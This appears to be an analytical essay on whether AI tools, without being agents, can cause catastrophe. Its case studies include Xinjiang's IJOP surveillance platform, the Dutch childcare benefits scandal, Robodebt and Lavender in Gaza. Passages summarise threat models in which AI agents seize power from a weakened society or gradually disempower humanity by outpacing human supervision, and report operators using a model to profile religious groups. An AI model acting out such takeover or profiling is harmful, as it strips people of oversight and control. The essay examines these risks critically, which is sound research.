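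This answer doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since restrictions inside a model also fail, and more easily, but it does show how much they ask of governments. If an email filter misses a phishing message, someone loses a password and the filter can be improved the next day, whereas if a missed DNA order started a pandemic, improving the screening afterward would be too late to prevent it. It therefore seems reasonable to also limit access to the few most dangerous design programs, even though some people will get around the limits.

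### When a design would be enough

None of these experiments hurt anyone, so they aren't counterexamples to any of the three claims about agency, and the case against those claims has to rest on a scenario. In the most plausible one, an organised group with trained biologists asks a design program for a pathogen more dangerous than any the group could make from published research. The group sets the aim, makes the organism and releases it. The program contributes only the design, but without it the group would have to use a less dangerous pathogen. A DNA supplier, a frightened colleague or the police could stop the group at several points, and the program would do nothing to prevent them.

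The least certain step is the design itself, because nobody has shown that AI can produce one. Doing so would take more accurate models of biology, but a model can be accurate without having goals or the ability to act. Anyone who claims that a catastrophe requires an AI agent therefore has to assume that such designs are impossible or that defences will always catch them. Neither assumption looks safe, though better laws could make the second much safer.

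Extinction is harder to cause this way. Nielsen uses "existential risk" for both extinction and events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and suggests that war and collapsing infrastructure could turn such an event into extinction. That is possible, but people can isolate themselves, develop vaccines and wait. A virus can't plan around these defenses, although the people who released it could if they survived, and they might have a second virus ready.

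## Police surveillance in Xinjiang and the systems that followed

An AI-designed pathogen remains hypothetical, but governments already use AI tools against people they rule. The best-documented case is Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. From late 2016 the authorities there detained enormous numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims without trial, and a police computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) picked out many of them. IJOP compares records about residents and flags anything that looks irregular, but it cannot detain anybody itself, so police and Communist Party officials carry out the detentions.

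The campaign followed years of tension and violence. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government called its response the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

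### What the platform collects

Officials use the platform through a phone app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of that app, which Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered. The researchers had no password and never logged in, so the central system remained "largely a black box". The report therefore has stronger evidence of what the app told officials to do in late 2017 than of what the central computers did with the information officials entered.

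Some of the platform's data comes from machines. Cameras, some with facial recognition, film the streets, and other devices pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, people walk through "data doors" that read these codes from their phones without their knowledge. Drivers must swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also draws on data about electricity use and parcel deliveries.

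Officials enter the rest of the data by hand. Since 2014 the Xinjiang authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly, and some stay overnight in Muslim families' homes. The app prompts them to record a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious practice and contacts abroad, all linked to a national identity number. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, although the authorities mainly detain Turkic Muslims.

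### From a flag to a camp

A typical case goes through five steps:

1. The platform finds an irregularity. A phone may have dropped off the network, a household may be using more electricity than usual, or the person buying petrol may not be the car's registered owner.
2. It sends an "investigative mission" to an official, with details of the person.
3. The official questions the person or their relatives, and may search their phone. For unusual electricity use, the official picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or farming. Another option is "no explanation".
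4. The official reports whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation by the police.
5. Officials assess the people on the resulting lists and decide whom to detain.

The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who have given up their smartphones or seldom use their front door. The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. Suspicion extends to relatives, so police can investigate a person because someone in the family has a new phone number.

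One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones in the foreign country where he lived came with it installed. The police asked for a receipt and she sent one, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards. A student abroad said that her mother bought a phone card using her son's identity card and called her, and that the authorities then detained both mother and son.

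The process can be much shorter at checkpoints. When the equipment recognises someone on a list, the app gives officers one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Leaked police bulletins show what happened to people after the platform flagged them. In one week of June 2017, according to ICIJ, it produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508. Some of these 5,508 had disappeared, and others had died while somebody else kept using their identity cards. Counting both camps and arrests, officials detained about 67% of the people on the list. Including those they apparently would have detained if they could raises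 the figure to about 90%.

A later leak connects the platform to particular detainees. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) describes a list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had "apparently flagged" before officials assessed them and sent them to camps. Human Rights Watch concluded that officials had detained the vast majority of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

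Officials also decided when to release people. *The Karakax List* analyses a leaked document on 311 people from one county, all of whom had been in camps and had a relative who went abroad and did not return. For each person, the document records the evidence and the verdict on whether to release them.

### How many people, and China's account

Nobody outside the Chinese government has an exact count of the detainees, so estimates rely on former inmates, satellite images and government documents. In 2019 Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps, out of 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. According to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*, a United Nations human rights committee also heard credible reports of a million. LiCAS News' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* puts the number at up to 1.8 million since early 2017.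 Part of the gap may arise because a total over several years is higher than the number of people held at any one time.

China denies that there are detention camps in Xinjiang. In a statement published by ICIJ, the Chinese embassy in London said that vocational training centres had been set up to prevent terrorism, and that trainees there learned Mandarin, job skills and law, went home regularly and kept their personal freedom. It said the region had gone three years without a terrorist incident and called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

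The leaked camp manual is very hard to reconcile with this account. It requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes during meals and toilet breaks, and keep people for at least a year. An expert who examined the documents for ICIJ considered them authentic. Former detainees have described beatings, rape and deaths from lack of medical care. Even if the claim about terrorist incidents is true, it doesn't explain why police investigated people for behaviour with no clear connection to terrorism. Human Rights Watch says that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform singled out had no such connection.

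### Could a card index have done it?

Much of the persecution did not require a computer. Party leaders ordered the campaign and had the camps built. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that people can face punishment for an "abnormal" beard or a baby's religious name. ICIJ cites reports that police in some villages had orders to detain nearly 40% of the adults, which would require little more than a list of residents. Under Mao Zedong, decades before AI could have helped, police kept people in the places where they were registered to live.

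It is also unclear how much of the platform was AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to follow simple rules such as "if a, then b". James Mulvenon, the expert who examined the leaked documents, told ICIJ that it was a "cybernetic brain" that used machine learning in place of human judgement. Human Rights Watch has better evidence about the app, because its researchers could read the code, but they did not know how far the central system used more advanced methods. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six surveillance and scoring systems, concludes that simple rules decided who was detained, a more definite claim than Human Rights Watch, one of its sources, made.

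AI had a clearer role in collecting the data, since it let cameras recognise faces and number plates. Sania and colleagues also report that several "Uyghur detection" algorithms were connected to the cameras. Like the platform's rules, these algorithms return a result for people to act on.

The platform doesn't seem to have saved much labour, at least at first. Every flag led to a visit, an interview and a form. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were "tired and reddened".

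It added a way to connect records that would otherwise have stayed separate. A petrol station attendant has no reason to know who owns every car, and an electricity company doesn't know which of its customers have relatives abroad. By combining such records, the police could find people who had done nothing a neighbour or patrolling officer would notice. They could also update their suspicions daily and apply them at every checkpoint.

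The surveillance mattered most for people outside the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. Police told him to avoid public places and said, "They update the list every day." Another time, an alarm went off at a checkpoint on his way back from a water park, and he spent the next weeks at home.

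Human Rights Watch compares these restrictions to those of the Mao era, with the difference that modern Xinjiang's economy needs workers who can move around. The platform lets the authorities confine one person to a camp, another to a house and a third to a county, while everyone else goes to work. Police with paper files could have banned travel for everyone, but they probably could not have enforced so many different restrictions on millions of people.

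The authorities could therefore have used a card index to choose whom to send to the camps, but not to track the people who remained outside. Sania and colleagues mention Nazi Germany's use of IBM's punched-card machines to help organise genocide as an early example of technology used for repression.

### Persecution without an AI agent

Party leaders set the aim and made the plan, and police and other officials carried it out. The platform sent officials instructions, which they often followed, so it was less passive than a fraud score that has no effect until someone reads it. But on the available evidence it was still a tool, because it applied rules that people had written and did not work out its own way to reach a goal. If every official had ignored its messages, nobody would have gone to a camp because of them.

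Those officials were in the best position to stop the harm, and they seldom did. Automation bias may explain part of this, but they had stronger reasons to go along. The app scored their performance and recorded their location when they submitted information. Their superiors told them that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, so clearing too many people could be dangerous. Human review gives little protection when the reviewers are afraid of the people who run the system.

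Detaining perhaps a million people, mostly for their religion, their relatives or their everyday habits, is mass persecution, and so a catastrophe by the definition used here. It would not meet the stricter threshold that Chin mentions. A later government could not give detainees back the years they lost, but it could close the camps and switch off the platform, so this is not an existential catastrophe.

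Whether Xinjiang refutes the claim that only an AI agent can cause a catastrophe depends on how much difference AI tools made. The case is weak if the persecution consists only of the camps, because the authorities could probably have filled them without AI. It is much stronger if the persecution also includes the control of the roughly 12 million Turkic Muslims outside the camps. This broader view seems right, since people who dare not enter a shopping centre or telephone a daughter abroad are victims too. On that view, Xinjiang is a real catastrophe to which AI tools contributed substantially, although nobody can say how much smaller it would have been without them.

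### Facial recognition and later protests

In Xinjiang the cameras, camps and extra police arrived together, so it is hard to tell what the cameras achieved on their own. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses data from across China to examine whether local unrest leads governments to buy facial recognition, and whether buying it reduces later unrest.

The researchers combined records of 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. This let them compare when and where unrest happened with when and where officials bought the technology.

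Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led to more purchases of facial recognition, which in turn suppressed later unrest. They also found that suppressing unrest benefited innovation in AI, and MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes the result as a cycle. Repression seems to have helped innovation in this industry, although many people have hoped that it would eventually hold back a dictatorship's technology.

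The finding that unrest leads to purchases is easier to accept than the finding that purchases reduce unrest. Protests often die down anyway, and a city that buys cameras after a riot may also hire more police, arrest the organisers or give in to some of the protesters' demands. Any estimate of the cameras' effect has to account for these other explanations. The unrest data come largely from news reports, so better censorship could make a city look calmer than it is. Even a real drop in local protests may do little to make the government more secure, since most of them pose little threat to it.

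Moscow is a more direct example of how facial recognition can discourage protest. The city introduced a system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay metro fares by face. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Police also arrested many former protesters shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. The software only had to match faces to names, because officers already knew whom they wanted to keep off the streets.

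### Language models and Venezuela

The app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from 2017, before governments had language models that could read and write. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), studies how newer systems are changing human rights in China. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025) summarises the report's conclusion that AI is turning political control in China into a sophisticated instrument that the state can easily expand. The foundation campaigns against dictatorships and supported the research, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation but not to dismiss the findings.

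Fergus Ryan, the report's first author, argues in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that the state, which already watches people, can now also use generative AI to distort their picture of what is happening around them. This could make surveillance less necessary, because people who never hear about a protest can't join it.

Language models could also take over some of the work that officials in Xinjiang did by hand. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that operators had used its model Claude to compile files on religious and Tibetan groups. A model that only summarises documents somebody gives it is a tool, but if it also searches for sources and chooses which leads to follow, it is acting as an agent. With such an agent, officials would have less visiting and typing to do, and a government could investigate many more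 people without employing more staff.

A second ASPI report warns that Venezuela may be one of the first countries outside China to use the newer Chinese systems for political control, according to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026). In 2025 the Venezuelan government signed a memorandum with the Chinese company iFlytek to integrate its AI into government systems, and officials have spoken publicly of using Chinese AI for security and surveillance. A memorandum is only a statement of intent, so this evidence suggests what Venezuela may do but doesn't show that it has used the systems this way.

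DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026) describes a surveillance network in Venezuela that cost more than a billion dollars and covers about 27 million people, with cameras, drones, intercepted communications and searches of people's devices. Much of the equipment came from Chinese suppliers. US forces removed President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but DFRLab found the network still fully operational afterwards. Surveillance did not keep Maduro in office, which is one reason to doubt claims that it can make a regime permanent. But a surveillance network can outlast the ruler who paid for it, so his successors don't have to build their own.

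### Six systems under different governments

Sania and colleagues asked whether the features that make such systems useful for repression are found mainly in dictatorships. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies. To check, they traced each of six systems through ten stages, from the original idea through testing and launch to its current state.

| System | Where | Use | Current state |
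|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Shut down |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Recommends military targets | Reportedly out of use |
| IJOP | Xinjiang | Flags residents to police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payment and police searches | Expanding |

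They identified six features that can help a government to repress people:

- Overreliance on automation. Lavender's operators, for instance, could leave decisions to the system.
- Mass integration and centralisation of data, most obviously in Xinjiang.
- Use of civil or military systems for control, as when Moscow's police turned a payment system against protesters.
- Gaps in oversight and regulation. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.
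- Users who don't comply with safeguards. American officers must give a reason for searching Flock Safety's records, but many enter something too vague for anyone to check.
- Harm to protected groups. In tests, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

These features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. None depends on very advanced AI, so Sania and colleagues argue that governments should treat AI-enabled repression as a present danger rather than wait for more capable systems. They also found that a system can be hard to control even without a single powerful owner. Many separate customers own the data that Flock Safety's cameras collect, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for the whole network.

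The study shows that a democracy can have the parts of a repressive system, but not how often a democracy puts them together. The researchers chose six very different systems, relied on public information in English and looked for features that help repression, leaving those that prevent it for later research. The shared features also don't show that a payment system in Moscow, a welfare check in Amsterdam and a detention campaign in Xinjiang are comparably dangerous.

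The fates of the two systems suggest that institutions still matter a great deal. Amsterdam let outsiders evaluate SlimmeCheck and disclosed the results of its pilot. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits, and officials cited evidence that it performed worse than the existing non-AI method. No pilot results for the IJOP have appeared, and the police who run it answer only to the Communist Party.

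## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and whether such harms add up to a catastrophe

Amsterdam shut down SlimmeCheck after a pilot, but by then the national tax authority had spent years scoring parents who claimed childcare benefits. It falsely accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scoring program was a tool, much like the fraud score in the invented benefits office, so the case tests the claim that AI cannot cause serious harm unless it is an agent. It also raises the harder question of whether enough injustices of this kind could add up to a catastrophe.

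### How the tax authority scored parents

The Dutch state introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It covers up to 96% of the costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement afterwards and reclaims any excess. From 2011 the government enforced the rules more and more harshly because it feared fraud. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model" to pick out suspicious applications.

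Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, relying mainly on an investigation that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in July 2020. The process had four steps:

1. Developers built the model from past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored.
2. The model added points for each of several dozen risk factors, with more points for factors that carried more weight. The total was the risk score.
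3. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores.
4. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, without any information about why they had scored so highly.

Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust its scoring without a programmer writing the change. This didn't make it an agent, because it never worked out what to do about a family.

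One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose, using invented numbers, that not being Dutch adds three points and officials review every application that scores sixteen or more. Two families with identical finances and paperwork each score fourteen on everything else. The non-Dutch family's total is seventeen, so it comes under investigation while the Dutch family keeps its money. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this and seems right, since a model that adds points for not being Dutch is using nationality even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike.

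A press report in the AI Incident Database, citing the newspaper Trouw, lists low income and dual nationality as major risk indicators. The second indicator is hard to reconcile with Amnesty's account, because someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport is a Dutch citizen. The cabinet later admitted that the tax authority was more likely to investigate parents with a second nationality, but officials' own searches could also explain that.

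A model built from past cases can also reproduce past prejudices. Suppose 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents apply for benefits, and 5% of the applications in each group contain an error. If officials checked 100 of the Dutch parents and 400 of the foreign parents, they would find about 5 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that counted every unchecked application as correct would rate foreign parents as four times as likely to make a mistake.

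### What a high score cost a family

When the model selected a family, the family's payments stopped immediately. Officials asked the parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, and often refused to explain what was missing. They could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If the childcare contract lacked a signature, or the parents paid their own share late, the tax authority could reclaim all the benefits it had paid and stop future ones. The debt could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

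Parents with the fraud label were given a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked their intent. The second label barred them from repaying in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received larger benefits. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages ended.

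The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. This gave officials a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation of fraud was true.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. About 69,500 had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, though these are applications, not confirmed victims. The government had assessed nearly all of these applications by the end of 2025. Each confirmed victim received at least €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.

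Parents with larger losses can claim compensation for additional damage. Work on these claims was still under way in March 2026, when the junior finance minister wrote to parliament about them (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). The parliamentary finance committee was still questioning the government about the compensation programme that month (Vaste Kamercommissie voor Financiën, 2026). Amnesty objected in 2021 that the original scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself.

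### The model, the law and the officials

Amnesty calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. The model mainly affected which families came under suspicion, while the recovery rules determined how much they had to repay. If the tax authority had chosen families at random under the same rules, it would probably have ruined a similar number of people, though a smaller share of them would have been foreigners. With the same model but different rules, it might have just sent a parent a letter asking her to add a missing signature.

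Officials also used nationality to look for fraud without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it, at least 97% of whom were not covered by the original alert. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". As with the ethnic targeting by police in Xinjiang, people chose whom to suspect, and here they needed only a database query to do it.

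It is therefore hard to estimate how many people were harmed because of the model. But families did lose payments because of its scores, and officials would almost certainly have left some families alone if the model had not used citizenship as a factor. This is enough to refute the claim that AI must be an agent to cause serious harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without machine learning. From the mid-2010s, the government looked for overpaid welfare by taking a person's yearly income from tax records, spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and comparing the average with the income they had reported. This method produces errors whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the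 thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing.

The government sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people and left them to prove the calculation wrong. It later accepted that debts based on averaging had no legal basis, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt makes it even clearer that serious harm doesn't require an agent. It also makes the Dutch case seem less about AI, since a government can cause this kind of harm with simple arithmetic if it has everyone's records and puts the burden of proof on the accused.

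### Can smaller harms add up?

Neither scandal was a catastrophe. Many families suffered grave harm, but not on the scale of a famine or a great war. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use AI to look for benefit fraud, and the Danish and French systems assign more risk to some people because of their nationality or low income. But if ten countries each had a scandal like the Dutch one, the result would be ten serious harms, and not obviously a catastrophe. To become one, the harms would have to make each other worse, or damage whatever people rely on to recover from them.

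In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. On this "accumulative" hypothesis, many disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, on which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

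Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society recovers from them. Suppose, for illustration, that a society has 100 points of resilience and AI takes away four a year. If courts, journalists and elections restore four a year, the harms don't accumulate, however unjust each case is. If they restore only three, the society loses one point a year.

If each ten points lost also reduces the yearly repair by one point, because the harm weakens the institutions that do the repair, the first ten points are lost in ten years, the next ten in five, and the ten after that in a little over three. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore depends less on how much harm AI does than on whether the harm outpaces repair and weakens it.

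### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm". By 2040, AI assistants and agents help to run homes, industries and cities, and several kinds of harm have built up:

- **Manipulation:** Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
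- **Surveillance and lost trust:** Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic trouble:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Violations of rights:** AI systems subject people to discriminatory profiling that nobody has to explain or answer for.

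Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have set them against one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems, which hardly mattered before, now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

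The Dutch scandal was a violation of rights, and such violations contribute surprisingly little to the scenario. If nobody in 2040 used discriminatory profiling, the power would still fail and the markets would still crash. Profiling might make people trust the authorities less, but the cyberattack and the wars cause most of the damage. So even if the scenario is plausible, it doesn't show that harms like the Dutch one add up to a catastrophe.

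The final step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most of those economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would last. She accepts that researchers still need to test the hypothesis, for example with simulations.

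### Interacting harms and existing dangers

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) looks more closely at how the harms might interact. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be, or will lead to, an existential catastrophe. He defends each claim only as plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong.

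His main idea is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up the money and staff that other problems need, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

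The evidence for these links is uneven. Bales cites historical work on how inequality leads to instability, but economists disagree about whether AI will cause lasting unemployment. He accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. His example of a cyberattack, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million, a large loss but far from a collapse. He also notes that one harm can reduce others, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation.

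Bales begins by assuming that no AI agent will have insatiable goals and that no single group will dominate the world. He drops these assumptions when he describes how a polycrisis might end. A few people could gain extreme power using surveillance and autonomous armies, competing groups could hand most important decisions to AI, or AI agents could seize power from a society too weak to resist. The last two endings require AI agents, and the first relies on them if the armies choose and carry out their own actions. Bales therefore shows more clearly how tools could create the conditions for a catastrophe than how they could bring one about.

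*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a more modest argument that avoids this problem. It suggests that even AI no more capable than it was in 2022 may make other existential dangers more likely, as Ord says a war between great powers would. It concentrates on power and information. For example, fear of losing an AI race could push states into a new cold war, leave them less willing to cooperate and increase the chance of fighting.

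Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI tools raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, and that one such war in fifty led to an existential catastrophe. The tools would then add 5% × 2%, or 0.1 percentage points, to the existential risk. That increase would matter a great deal, and it would not require an AI agent. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis rather than an estimate, and they don't weigh AI's benefits against the added danger. Their argument also fits surveillance and arms races much better than unfair benefit decisions, because it's unclear which existential danger a Dutch-style scandal would make more likely.

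### Do institutions repair the damage?

All of these arguments depend on how well people correct mistakes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they describe society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people usually react to a new technology, argue about it and organise against it.

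The Dutch case supports him up to a point, because the scandal did not make the Netherlands progressively less able to respond to scandals. Journalists and politicians pursued it, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned a month later. The government then paid compensation, and the European Union has since banned some kinds of social scoring.

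But the correction was slow. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The public learned of the scandal in 2018, and the government resigned nearly eight years after the tax authority introduced the model.

Secrecy about the model was part of the problem. Journalists and members of parliament, like the officials and the parents, couldn't get a useful explanation of how it worked. This is evidence for one step in the accumulative argument, because the tool that helped cause the harm also made that harm harder to discover.

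Later in 2021, after the resignation, Amnesty International complained that the government had not learned enough from the scandal. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Amnesty has made a similar complaint about the algorithms that look for welfare fraud in Denmark, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024).

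Jedlička doesn't think opposition makes everyone safe. He expects AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming, as they do in a bank run. That conflict could stop a slow decline, or it could be more dangerous than the decline.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The people who corrected the Dutch scandal could do so because the government still needed their votes, taxes and work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if governments no longer needed people, and argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system plotting to take it.

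Their argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human labour. Voting and boycotts also help. A person can buy a cup of coffee because she earns a wage, and the farmers, drivers and baristas who provide it do so because they need wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, much of that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

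Something similar could happen to governments. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. It would also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Culture has a comparable limit, since an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of them. Such an ideology might survive if machines could spread it among themselves.

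Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. That would solve immediate poverty, but people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. At first, people might be richer than ever but have less say. In the worst case, they could no longer afford food or land because AI companies had outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the process effectively irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

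Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, which is a demanding condition. The Dutch parents had almost no influence over the tax authority for years, but they still had lawyers, newspapers and elections. Those protections would be much weaker in the world that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, so the Dutch recovery doesn't refute their argument. But there is little direct evidence for it, because no society has yet replaced most of its workers. Their best evidence is a comparison with oil states, which still need many human officials.

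### Who does the work?

*Gradual Disempowerment* seems to show that an existential catastrophe could happen without AI seeking power, but not that it could happen without AI agents. In the paper, AI systems make investments, choose suppliers, enforce laws and fight wars, often too quickly for people to supervise them. An AI system that does such work from day to day is an agent, even if its only goal is to run a warehouse. It could follow its instructions perfectly and still contribute to the catastrophe.

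Tools alone would leave the process incomplete. If an AI system only recommends an arrest, the state still needs a police officer to make it, and the officer can refuse. If it only recommends a supplier, someone still earns a wage for placing the order. According to Kulveit and colleagues, being needed gives people influence, and these people keep some of it.

However, they might not use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it more and more often. People keep their votes and their official authority, but eventually lose the knowledge they need to challenge the machines. This could begin with tools, since a Dutch official who had to review a high score without knowing the reasons for it already had little basis for disagreeing. But a society that follows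 bad advice can stop following it, as long as enough people still know how to do the work.

Tools can also make many workers unnecessary without replacing everyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. If one clerk with a good program can do the work of ten, the other nine lose their jobs and bargaining power, while the remaining clerk and especially the employer may gain influence. With tools alone, a few people gaining power over everyone else is a likelier danger than everyone losing power.

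## Machines that only advise: target lists in Gaza and false missile warnings

People who act on a tool's advice can also refuse it. How much this protects anyone depends on whether they have the time and grounds to disagree. War is a harder test of this protection than a benefits office, because a decision may take seconds and a person killed by mistake can't be compensated.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

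In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to kill (Abraham 2024, *'Lavender'*). He relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said, so the account of how the army used Lavender rests largely on their testimony, which the army disputes.

According to the officers, Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for others like them. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed wing. Changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant could raise the score. The army chose the cut-off score for the list, which held up to 37,000 names at its peak.

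Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). A second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a listed man had come home, often to his family. The officers said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

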